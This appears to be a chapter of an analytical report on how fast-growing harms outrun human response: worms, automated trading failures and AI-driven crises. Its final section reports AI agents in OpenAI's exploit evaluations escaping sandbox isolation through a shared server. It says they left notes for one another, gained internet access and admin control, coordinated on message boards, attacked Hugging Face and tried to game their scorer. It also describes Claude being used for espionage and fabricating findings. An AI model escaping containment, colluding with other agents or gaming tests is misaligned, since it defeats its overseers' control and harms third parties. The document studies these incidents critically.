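How much a delay costs depends on how the harm grows. In the bakery example, ten bakers spoil ten cakes an hour, so each extra hour costs ten cakes. A worm is different because every copy makes more copies. If it doubles in a time *T* and people take a time *L* to respond, the harm grows during the delay by a factor of

*2^(L/T)*

If a harm doubles at a regular interval, each additional interval of delay doubles it again. Something that doubles once a year would grow by a factor of nearly forty in the five years and three months between the proposal of the AI Act and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

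The number of machines infected by the Code Red worm doubled about every 37 minutes. If administrators took an hour to respond, that number would roughly triple (2^(60/37) ≈ 3.1). This is bad but manageable, and an hour-long emergency meeting might even be worthwhile if it led to a better response.

A worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, appeared on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that it doubled every 8.5 seconds during its first minute. If nothing slowed it, it would grow from one machine to 75,000 in 16.2 doublings, which takes 138 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes. Code Red would need ten hours for the same growth. (The estimate for Slammer seems to come from each copy infecting seven machines a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. With continuous growth at that rate, the number would actually double in about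 6 seconds and reach 75,000 in about 1.6 minutes.)

The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes of code, about three lines of text, and its author had made two mistakes in the part that generated random addresses. It spread quickly because it fitted into a single packet of data that could infect a vulnerable database server on arrival, so each copy could send packets as fast as its internet connection allowed. Code Red, an earlier worm, had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, and it spent most of its time waiting because most addresses never replied. Early copies of Slammer averaged about 4,000 attempts a second, compared with about eleven for Code Red.

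Slammer spread more slowly than the formula predicts. It matched the simple model for about the first 40 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak. After about three minutes, its copies were together sending more than 55 million packets a second, and many networks could carry no more. About 14,000 copies could have sent that many packets at the early average rate, so additional copies mostly took bandwidth from the others. Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 machines altogether.

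Any worm also runs out of targets. Epidemiologists describe this with an equation in which *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable population and *β* is the rate at which each infected machine reaches vulnerable ones at the start:

*di/dt = βi(1 − i)*

While *i* is small, the last factor is close to one and growth is exponential. As *i* approaches one, that factor approaches zero and the spread stops. One hour is more than 420 of Slammer's doubling times, so without this ceiling the formula would predict an absurd growth factor of 128 digits.

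Many sites responded to the Slammer worm within an hour by blocking all packets addressed to port 1434, the numbered channel through which it entered. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that this relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. An hour was a good response time for a Saturday, but limiting the spread would have required a response within about ten minutes.

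Slammer's traffic alone disrupted cash machines, flights and the data terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle, though the worm carried no instructions to destroy data. Administrators could block port 1434, which it used, without much thought because few important services relied on it. Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, the block could have done more harm than the worm. Administrators would then have had to weigh that harm before acting, which would have taken longer.

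Microsoft released the relevant patches 23 days before the main Code Red outbreak and about six months before Slammer. People had plenty of time to install them beforehand, but almost no time to respond once the worms were spreading.

### How fast a defence would have to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues estimated how quickly defenders would have to react to contain a worm. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, inform every participating network and activate the defence. Their simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion internet addresses and ten attempts a second from each infected machine. To count as contained, the worm had to reach no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines within 24 hours in 95 per cent of simulated outbreaks. They didn't rely on the average outbreak because a worm that finds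 several targets early by chance spreads much faster. After four hours without any defence, the average outbreak had reached 55 per cent of vulnerable machines, but a fast one could reach 80 per cent.

The simulation tested two defences against the worm. One was blacklisting, in which networks refuse all traffic from each machine known to be infected. It worked only when the reaction time was under 20 minutes. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second took about 20 minutes on average to find one. If defenders cut machines off sooner than that, each infected machine passes the worm to fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out; otherwise it keeps growing.

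With content filtering, networks block any packet that contains the worm's pattern. Defenders need to identify the pattern only once to stop every copy, including those on machines they don't know about. This defence worked with a reaction time of up to two hours.

A faster worm shortens these times. At a hundred attempts a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting, or 18 minutes with filtering, to keep infections to 10 per cent. At a thousand attempts a second, they had to begin filtering within about 2 minutes. Slammer's copies were faster still but had fewer vulnerable machines to find. If the two-hour figure is scaled to Slammer's early speed and 75,000 targets, defenders have about a minute and a half. In the earlier Code Red outbreak, administrators could not routinely respond within 24 hours.

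All these results assume that every network takes part. In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 best-connected networks, mostly large internet providers, filtered the worm's traffic. They covered nearly all the routes between vulnerable machines. Even with a reaction time under a second, a worm making a hundred attempts a second still reached at least 18 per cent of machines, because it kept spreading along the few unfiltered routes.

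Filtering by the 100 well-connected networks was much more effective than filtering by more than 5,000 customer networks, because large providers also carry other networks' traffic. Persuading 100 organisations is easier than persuading 5,000, but they still form 4,950 pairs. A provider that filters also risks annoying its own customers by blocking legitimate traffic, while much of the benefit goes to other providers' customers. Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and response would have to be automatic, and called building such a system a daunting task.

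These simulations model the internet of 2001, so the exact times do not apply to present networks, but the relationships behind them still hold. Defenders have a tenth of the time if a worm spreads ten times faster or has ten times as many targets.

### When correction itself comes too late

People want to keep some fast processes running under control. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a process by observing and correcting it, gives a limit on how late the corrections can come.

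When the water in an unfamiliar shower is cold, you turn the tap towards hot. Nothing happens for a few seconds, so you turn it further, and then the water scalds you. The mistake is turning the tap again before the first turn has taken effect.

The problem is worse if the error grows by itself. Let *x* be the distance between a process and where people want it to be, for example between a price and its normal level. Left alone, *x* grows at a rate *a*. People apply a correction of strength *k*, in proportion to the distance they observe, but it takes effect only after a delay *d*:

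*dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − d)*

The first term is growth, which depends on the present distance from the target, and the second is the correction, which depends on an earlier distance. If *k* is no larger than *a*, the correction is too weak to bring the process back. If *k* is too large, the correction continues after the error has disappeared and pushes the process past its target. People then correct in the other direction, again too late, and each swing is larger than the last.

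A longer delay leaves less room between too weak and too strong. When *a* × *d* is 0.5, any correction between 1 and about 2.5 times the growth rate will work. At 0.9, the correction must be between 1 and about 1.17 times the growth rate, so people would have to judge it very accurately. At 1 there is no room left, and a correction of any strength fails. People can therefore stabilise the process in this way only if

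*a × d < 1*

The growth rate *a* equals 0.693 divided by the doubling time, so the delay must be less than about 1.44 doubling times. The limit would be 53 minutes for a process that doubles as fast as Code Red and about 12 seconds for one as fast as Slammer.

The 20-minute limit on blacklisting is the same condition in another setting. Each infected machine found *β* new ones per unit of time, and blacklisting worked when *β* times the reaction time was below one. Blacklisting blocks infected machines one at a time, always using old information. Content filtering could start much later because it stops the whole outbreak at once, whatever its size. The limit therefore applies to steering a process. Someone who can switch the process off can act later, but has to accept any harm it does before then.

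A good predictive model relaxes the limit even for steering. If people know the growth rate and keep track of pending corrections, they can forecast where the process will be when their next correction takes effect, and respond to that forecast instead of the old measurement. With a perfect model, they could in principle cope with any fixed delay.

Real models have errors, which grow along with the process. Over a delay of ten doubling times, a single case that people missed at the start becomes 1,024. If they underestimate the growth rate by 10 per cent, their forecast for the end of the delay is half the true figure. People can therefore tolerate a long delay most easily when they already understand the process well, which is unlikely in a new kind of emergency.

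### Harm that arrives all at once

Some fast failures reach their victims directly from a single source instead of spreading from one victim to the next. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on companies' computers and regularly downloads new information about threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update with a fault that crashed Windows. Computers that were online downloaded the file from CrowdStrike, and many crashed, restarted and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

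CrowdStrike already had a connection to every computer that the update crashed, so the update did not have to spread from one computer to another, and the formula for doubling does not apply. The company withdrew the faulty file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. That was quick, considering that its staff had to notice the crashes, connect them with the update and replace the file. Computers that first came online after 05:27 did not receive it.

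The withdrawal stopped the harm from spreading, but it didn't repair most of the computers that had already crashed, because a machine that cannot finish starting up usually cannot download a correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and where the disk was encrypted they first had to find its recovery key. Repairs therefore took much longer than the software had taken to spread the fault. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July that more than 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

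Whether a response comes too late depends on how fast the harm grows, how long people take to respond, and whether the harm has a ceiling or people can undo it. The first two matter only in relation to each other, so slowing the harm tenfold helps as much as responding ten times faster, which a committee could not achieve through practice. Moore and colleagues cite a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer did this, it could slow a worm by as much as ten times with little effect on ordinary use.

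Even when the total damage has a limit, a fast process may reach it before anyone acts, as Slammer did, and a prompt response then prevents as little damage as a slow one. In such cases, the chance of repairing the damage matters most. Restarting a computer removed Code Red from it, and SVB's depositors had access to their money again on Monday, but the deaths on 11 September could not be reversed.

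## What happened when automated trading outran its supervisors?

Exchanges record every order, so investigators can often work out what fast software did to within a fraction of a second. Financial markets therefore provide some of the best evidence on what happens when people cannot keep up with software. But they may make the danger look milder than it would be elsewhere, because prices can return to where they were and exchanges can cancel completed trades, while most systems lack these means of repair.

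### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2:30 p.m. in New York on Thursday 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, had already fallen about 2.5 per cent as investors worried about Greek government debt. Staff at the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the rest of the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited text of their summary.

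The trouble started in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so its price follows the share market as a whole. The exchange holds waiting buy orders at various prices. Someone making a large sale uses up the highest-priced orders first and then has to accept lower prices. By 2:30, the waiting buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

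At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a further fall in shares it owned. (Many people blamed the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.) The fund company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

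The program treated heavy trading as a sign of many buyers, but trading can also be heavy because the same contracts are changing hands repeatedly. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software reacts to market data in milliseconds or less. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts at once, so they soon began to sell. From 2:41 to 2:44, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their own holdings by about 2,000. As volume rose, the program sold faster, and the price fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

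By 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts to one another. In the next 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but increased their net holdings by only about 200. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

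Much of that last drop took about half a second. Terrence Duffy, then executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, told a Senate subcommittee that sales of just 1,100 contracts had moved the price down by 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Some of these sales came from stop orders, which tell the exchange to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. A stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price from 1,062 to 1,060.25. This triggered further stop orders, which took it to 1,059, where another order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056. More stop orders were due to trigger at that price.

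At 2:45:28, CME's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had set it in advance to briefly stop matching buyers with sellers if stop orders threatened to move the price by more than six points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1,097.

No person could have decided to stop the market within that half second. Five seconds is also a short time for a person, and software presumably did much of the new buying too. The pause worked without anyone understanding what had gone wrong.

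### One-cent shares and cancelled trades

The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares fell furthest after it. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their software to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers.

The staff then had to work out whether the prices were data errors, whether the firm could bear further losses, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades but not others. Some people feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold they could follow only a few securities. The software had switched itself off at once, and the harm came from how long people took to decide whether to switch it back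 on, whereas the usual worry is that people take too long to switch a system off.

With no real buyers left, orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as one cent, which firms posted only because the rules required them always to quote some price. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had restricted trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but Duffy believed that orders went to other exchanges that had no similar rule.

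By about 3:00, most prices were back to normal. The Dow had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, but it closed only 348 points down. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 level. Sales at half price fell short of that threshold, so those sellers got nothing back. According to MarketWatch's text of the summary, doubt about which trades would stand gave firms another reason to stay out of the market when buyers were needed, because a firm that buys a share cheaply and immediately sells it elsewhere can lose heavily if an exchange cancels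 only the first trade.

### The dispute over causes

The selling program alone cannot explain the crash. It sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes after the pause, while the price was rising. Other investors reducing their holdings also sold heavily, and together with the program they sold over 80,000 contracts net by 2:45. Long-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

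Duffy denied that trading on CME's markets had caused the fall in shares, and called futures a moderating influence. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he testified four months before the regulators' staff reported. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry, reported that E-mini volume rose to eight times that of the main S&P 500 fund between 2:45 and 2:50. Most traders took this as a clear sign that futures were driving shares. Volume is weak evidence of which market moved the other, but Duffy acknowledged that futures slightly led the fund as prices fell.

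Another dispute is about the high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including which account made it. It found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This partly clears them of blame, but their normal practice of buying a little and quickly selling it again could not support a market where sellers far outnumbered buyers.

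In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to make the market look as if it was about to fall. They alleged that this deception, known as spoofing, had contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

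The best evidence that speed mattered is an earlier sale by the same mutual fund company. It sold at least as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May. The comparison is imperfect because the market was under unusual stress on 6 May. Still, five hours would have given slower investors time to notice low prices and decide to buy. The regulators' staff suggested that prices had moved too fast for these investors to be able or willing to buy.

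### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated SMARS, the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

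SMARS took a customer's order and split it into smaller ones. An old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, sent small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop when the customer's order was filled, but this didn't matter as long as nothing switched it on.

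The 2012 update replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of Knight's eight SMARS servers. No one checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On the eighth server, the setting that should have started the new feature started Power Peg instead.

The first warnings arrived at about 8:01 a.m. By the time the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

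Before the market opened, Knight received 212 customer orders that later triggered Power Peg. Once trading began, SMARS filled them over and over. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Getting rid of these positions cost over $460 million.

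Senior staff saw a large volume of positions build up as soon as the market opened. They were watching a screen that gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits for each account and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were in an account that Knight used for several purposes, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. While the technology team searched for the fault, SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

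The loss required both fast execution and slow diagnosis. A clerk who entered one wrong order every five seconds for 45 minutes would have made only 540 trades. If Knight had disconnected SMARS after one minute, the system would have made about 90,000 trades and lost around $10 million, assuming losses grew at a constant rate. Knight had already survived a loss of nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices. It fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly how to stop erroneous orders.

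Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing about Power Peg, but someone had to decide that an unexplained problem was serious enough to justify it. SMARS carried at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares, so stopping it over a false alarm would have been embarrassing and expensive. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

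An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions had accumulated evenly, they would have passed that limit in less than a second.

*Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Outside investors rescued it within days with $400 million, and it merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July. Power Peg, which could not keep count of its own trades, is a clear case of a simple system doing serious harm.

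### Price spikes too brief for people

Knight's staff had time to intervene, although they made the problem worse. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson, a physicist then at the University of Miami, Zhao and colleagues looked for events too fast for people to respond to. They searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row without rising, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under 1.5 seconds. They defined a spike the same way, but for rising prices.

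Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 very brief price crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the market. By comparison, they noted, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that she is in trouble. The statistical pattern of the events changed when they lasted less than about a second. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a transition to an all-machine market, in which crowds of similar algorithms compete and people can't intervene.

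Golub, Keane and Poon had already offered a simpler explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), based on events in four volatile months of the same period. They blamed market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader take one price after another on a single exchange without waiting to check whether another exchange has a better one. A single large order of this kind could produce ten price falls in a row without many algorithms being involved, and in principle a person could have placed it.

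Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, also found little evidence that fast traders cause sudden price jumps. On average, fast traders dampened a jump in a single share by trading against it, but they added to the pressure when several shares jumped at once.

The count establishes that prices regularly move too fast for anyone to react, but it is weaker evidence of danger. If a price drops and recovers within a second, only the people who traded in that second lose or gain, so it matters little that a supervisor couldn't react. The events would matter more if they could combine into a longer one, as the sales of 6 May 2010 did, but a count of separate events doesn't show how likely that is.

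### Forced selling in October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, after American stock markets had closed for the weekend, President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrency exchanges never close, and many of their customers trade with borrowed money. Within 24 hours, in the largest wave of forced closures on record, the exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions belonging to some 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass.

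Suppose a trader puts up $1,000, borrows $9,000 and buys $10,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls by 10 per cent, she loses her $1,000. The exchange protects itself by automatically selling her bitcoin shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price slightly and brings the next trader closer to a forced sale. The stop orders in the E-mini worked the same way, but crypto exchanges had no shared rule for pausing, and each kept selling.

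A trader can save her position by adding money, but only if she is awake and sees the fall in time. When a market moves several per cent within minutes, many people will not see it soon enough. The exchanges' software worked as its designers intended. They had chosen to protect the exchange from unpaid debts, and selling too early does that better than waiting for a customer to answer.

Markets recover from fast failures more reliably than the people and firms in them do. Bitcoin regained part of its loss in the days after it fell, but that did not help people whose holdings the exchanges had sold near the bottom. Knight's trades distorted the prices of many shares for less than an hour, but the firm did not get its money back. In 2010, even some investors who had simply sold at a bad moment were left with their losses because their trades fell outside the cancellation rule.

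### A model of faster crises

The software in these cases followed fairly simple rules. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada try to work out what would change if AI systems made the decisions. They adapt a standard economic model in which investors must choose between staying and running, for example by selling everything.

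In the model, the financial system has a strength *θ*, and a crisis happens if the share of investors who run is at least *θ*. Staying costs an investor *c* and earns *b* if there is no crisis. Running costs and earns nothing. Each investor has a slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ* and doesn't know what the others will do.

In the model's solution, an investor who is exactly undecided regards every possible share of investors running as equally likely, so she puts the chance of no crisis at *θ*. Staying is then worth *bθ* − *c* on average, which is zero when *θ* equals *c*/*b*. Below that level investors run and the system collapses, and above it they stay. If *c*/*b* is 0.4, any system with strength below 0.4 collapses.

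AI enters the model in three ways, one of which is speed. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that a fraction *μ* of investors are AI systems, which always get out when they try to run. Human investors are slower and get out only with probability *p*. The threshold becomes

*θ\* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]*

If *c*/*b* is 0.4 and people who try to get out in time succeed half the time, a market of people alone collapses when its strength is below 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.3 with equal numbers of people and AI systems, and to 0.4 with AI systems alone. If every strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely, replacing all the people with AI systems doubles the chance of a crisis from 20 to 40 per cent. The slowness of human investors protects the system, because many who want to get out cannot do so in time.

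AI systems may also have more accurate information, which doesn't move the threshold but makes the change there more abrupt. When investors' estimates are poor, a few run from a sound system and a few stay in a doomed one. When estimates are very good, nearly everyone stays if the system is just above the threshold and runs if it is just below, so a small piece of bad news can set off a complete run.

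AI systems may rely on the same data and similar methods. If investors give enough weight to information they all share, the model no longer predicts a single outcome. A market of the same strength may stay calm or collapse, depending on which everyone expects.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably smooth out everyday fluctuations but make crises faster and more severe, so that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. The equation supports only part of this. It shows why fast exits could make crises more likely, but it doesn't model elapsed time, since each investor decides once and speed appears only as a better chance of getting out. The claim about minutes and hours depends on a separate, informal argument that institutions will race to sell first. Danielsson and Uthemann did not test the model against data, and no one knows realistic values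 for *p* or *μ*.

They also cite Kirilenko and colleagues as showing that simple algorithms contributed to the 2010 crash by withdrawing from the market together. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that high-frequency traders in the E-mini kept trading as usual. The regulators' staff did describe a mass withdrawal, but mostly among firms trading individual shares.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that pauses and halts have contained the trouble high-frequency traders cause. They warn that an AI system might learn to anticipate a halt and trade around it, for instance by moving to a related market. This is conjecture, though the Accenture orders that apparently went to other exchanges in 2010 got around a restriction without any learning.

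### Two kinds of artificial investor

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of shares in an imaginary investment fund. The experiment gives some evidence on whether AI investors would rush to withdraw their money at the same time. The views are those of the researchers, not the bank.

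The longer working paper, *Ex Machina*, describes a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide whether to redeem their shares, meaning take their money out. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays up to 2, depending on the strength of the economy, again a number between 0 and 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each redemption makes staying less attractive. Below a strength of 0.5, everyone should redeem. Above about 0.77, everyone should stay whatever the others do. Between these levels, each investor should do what she expects the others to do.

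Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The Q-learning agents started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error over 500,000 repetitions. They kept a running estimate of how well each choice had worked and increasingly picked the better one. The other agents were copies of R1-0528, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2025. They received a written description of the game and reasoned about it once.

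When the fund could not default, both the Q-learning agents and the language models behaved sensibly at the extremes. In between, the Q-learning agents all switched at a single level from redeeming to staying, while some language models redeemed and others stayed.

The researchers then changed the fund to pay either 2 or nothing, with odds that kept the average return the same. An investor who cares only about average returns should not change her behaviour, and the language models didn't change theirs. The Q-learning agents all redeemed, even when the economy was strong and staying would have paid them more.

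A few defaults in a row can cause this. At a strength of 0.8, if nobody leaves, staying pays 1.6 on average and redeeming pays 1. Each agent gives its latest result a weight of one tenth, so five consecutive defaults reduce its estimate for staying from 1.6 to about 0.94. It then starts redeeming, and discovers that staying has become profitable again only when it tries staying at random, which it does less often as training goes on. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on a stove again, even a cold one. Once some agents redeem, the others earn less by staying, so they learn to redeem too.

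The language models were harder to predict. They were identical and had exactly the same instructions and information, but they reached different conclusions about what the others would do. When each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy's strength, they agreed much more closely on when to leave. This complicates the worry that shared data will make AI systems act alike.

The experiment compares methods of deciding and doesn't measure speed, since all the agents choose at the same moment. It also used only one language model, and newer ones might behave differently. The Q-learning agents provide the most useful result for the argument about speed, because trial-and-error learning is already common in automated trading. These agents all made the same bad decision without a fast trader to start a panic. If such agents were also fast, people would have little time to discover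 that the run was unjustified.

### The warnings of November 2026

Officials in Britain and the United States raised similar concerns in November 2026. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and leave markets short of willing buyers and sellers. Jakubowski (2026) reported the warning on 12 November in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

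Four days later, Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech in Milan. CNA reported that he was worried about traders who rely on AI models moving as a herd, and about self-learning algorithms that manipulate or destabilise markets. He also warned that, outside trading, AI agents acting legitimately for ordinary bank customers could move money fast enough to accelerate a bank run and overwhelm the usual safeguards.

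The Federal Reserve's latest survey on financial stability had just found that 87 per cent of its contacts regarded AI as a salient risk. That figure is weak evidence of concern about speed, because the concerns CNA listed were cyberattacks, complicated borrowing to pay for AI, and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices.

Of Barr's examples, the bank run differs most from the flash crash. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could already request withdrawals on their phones within minutes, and a software agent monitoring the news could do so while its owner slept. In the flash crash, futures traders returned after a five-second pause because low prices had made buying attractive. Pausing withdrawals gives depositors no such incentive to leave their money in the bank, and may persuade more of them to ask for it.

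## Have AI agents already acted faster than people could respond?

AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers several times since 2025, and the people responsible for the agents often found out weeks or months later. These delays support the argument from speed only if people would have responded in time to a slower agent. A slow break-in can also go unnoticed for months if nobody is checking for one.

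Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies whose models were involved. They have the records, but they also have an interest in describing the failures as ones they can fix.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them.

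People chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its busiest, it carried out several operations a second. But the attackers still had Claude wait for a person's approval before the most serious steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack or choosing which data to take.

Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and a person divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the results. The person's part therefore took roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the total time. If Claude had worked ten times faster and the reviews had taken just as long, the reviews would have taken at least a quarter of the total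 time.

Claude also made extra work for the attackers, who had to check its results because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations, and published its findings on 13 November. It gave no start date, so outsiders cannot calculate the response time. Disguise seems to have delayed detection more than speed did. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time.

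Speed may even have helped the defenders. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and the company took the rate of requests as proof that the AI was working by itself.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can exploit flaws in software. The agents taking the test were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but a shared server for installing software gave them a way out of this isolation.

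OpenAI's technical report traces the incident back to the spring of 2026. In May, agents in other experiments began leaving notes for one another on the server, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the internet access.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of a server, which they kept for more than a week. A monitoring tool reported unusual network activity the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

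The agents then overloaded the server, which stopped working late on 4 July. This led to another investigation. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the agents' access, blocked the weaknesses it had found and brought a rebuilt server online. The managers responsible for incident response still didn't realise how much the message board mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

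Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI had six weeks to respond after its staff first noticed the message board and eleven days after the June alert, so speed had little to do with this part of the failure. The people who investigated the June alert understood much of what was happening and decided to let the run continue. The attack came from later runs, so stopping that one might not have prevented it unless OpenAI had also kept the evaluations off until it understood what the agents were doing.

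### The attack of 11–13 July

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff from the evaluation organisation and a Redwood Research researcher found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of them with impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, the agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents on the shared server. One agent started a new message board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours.

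By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check.

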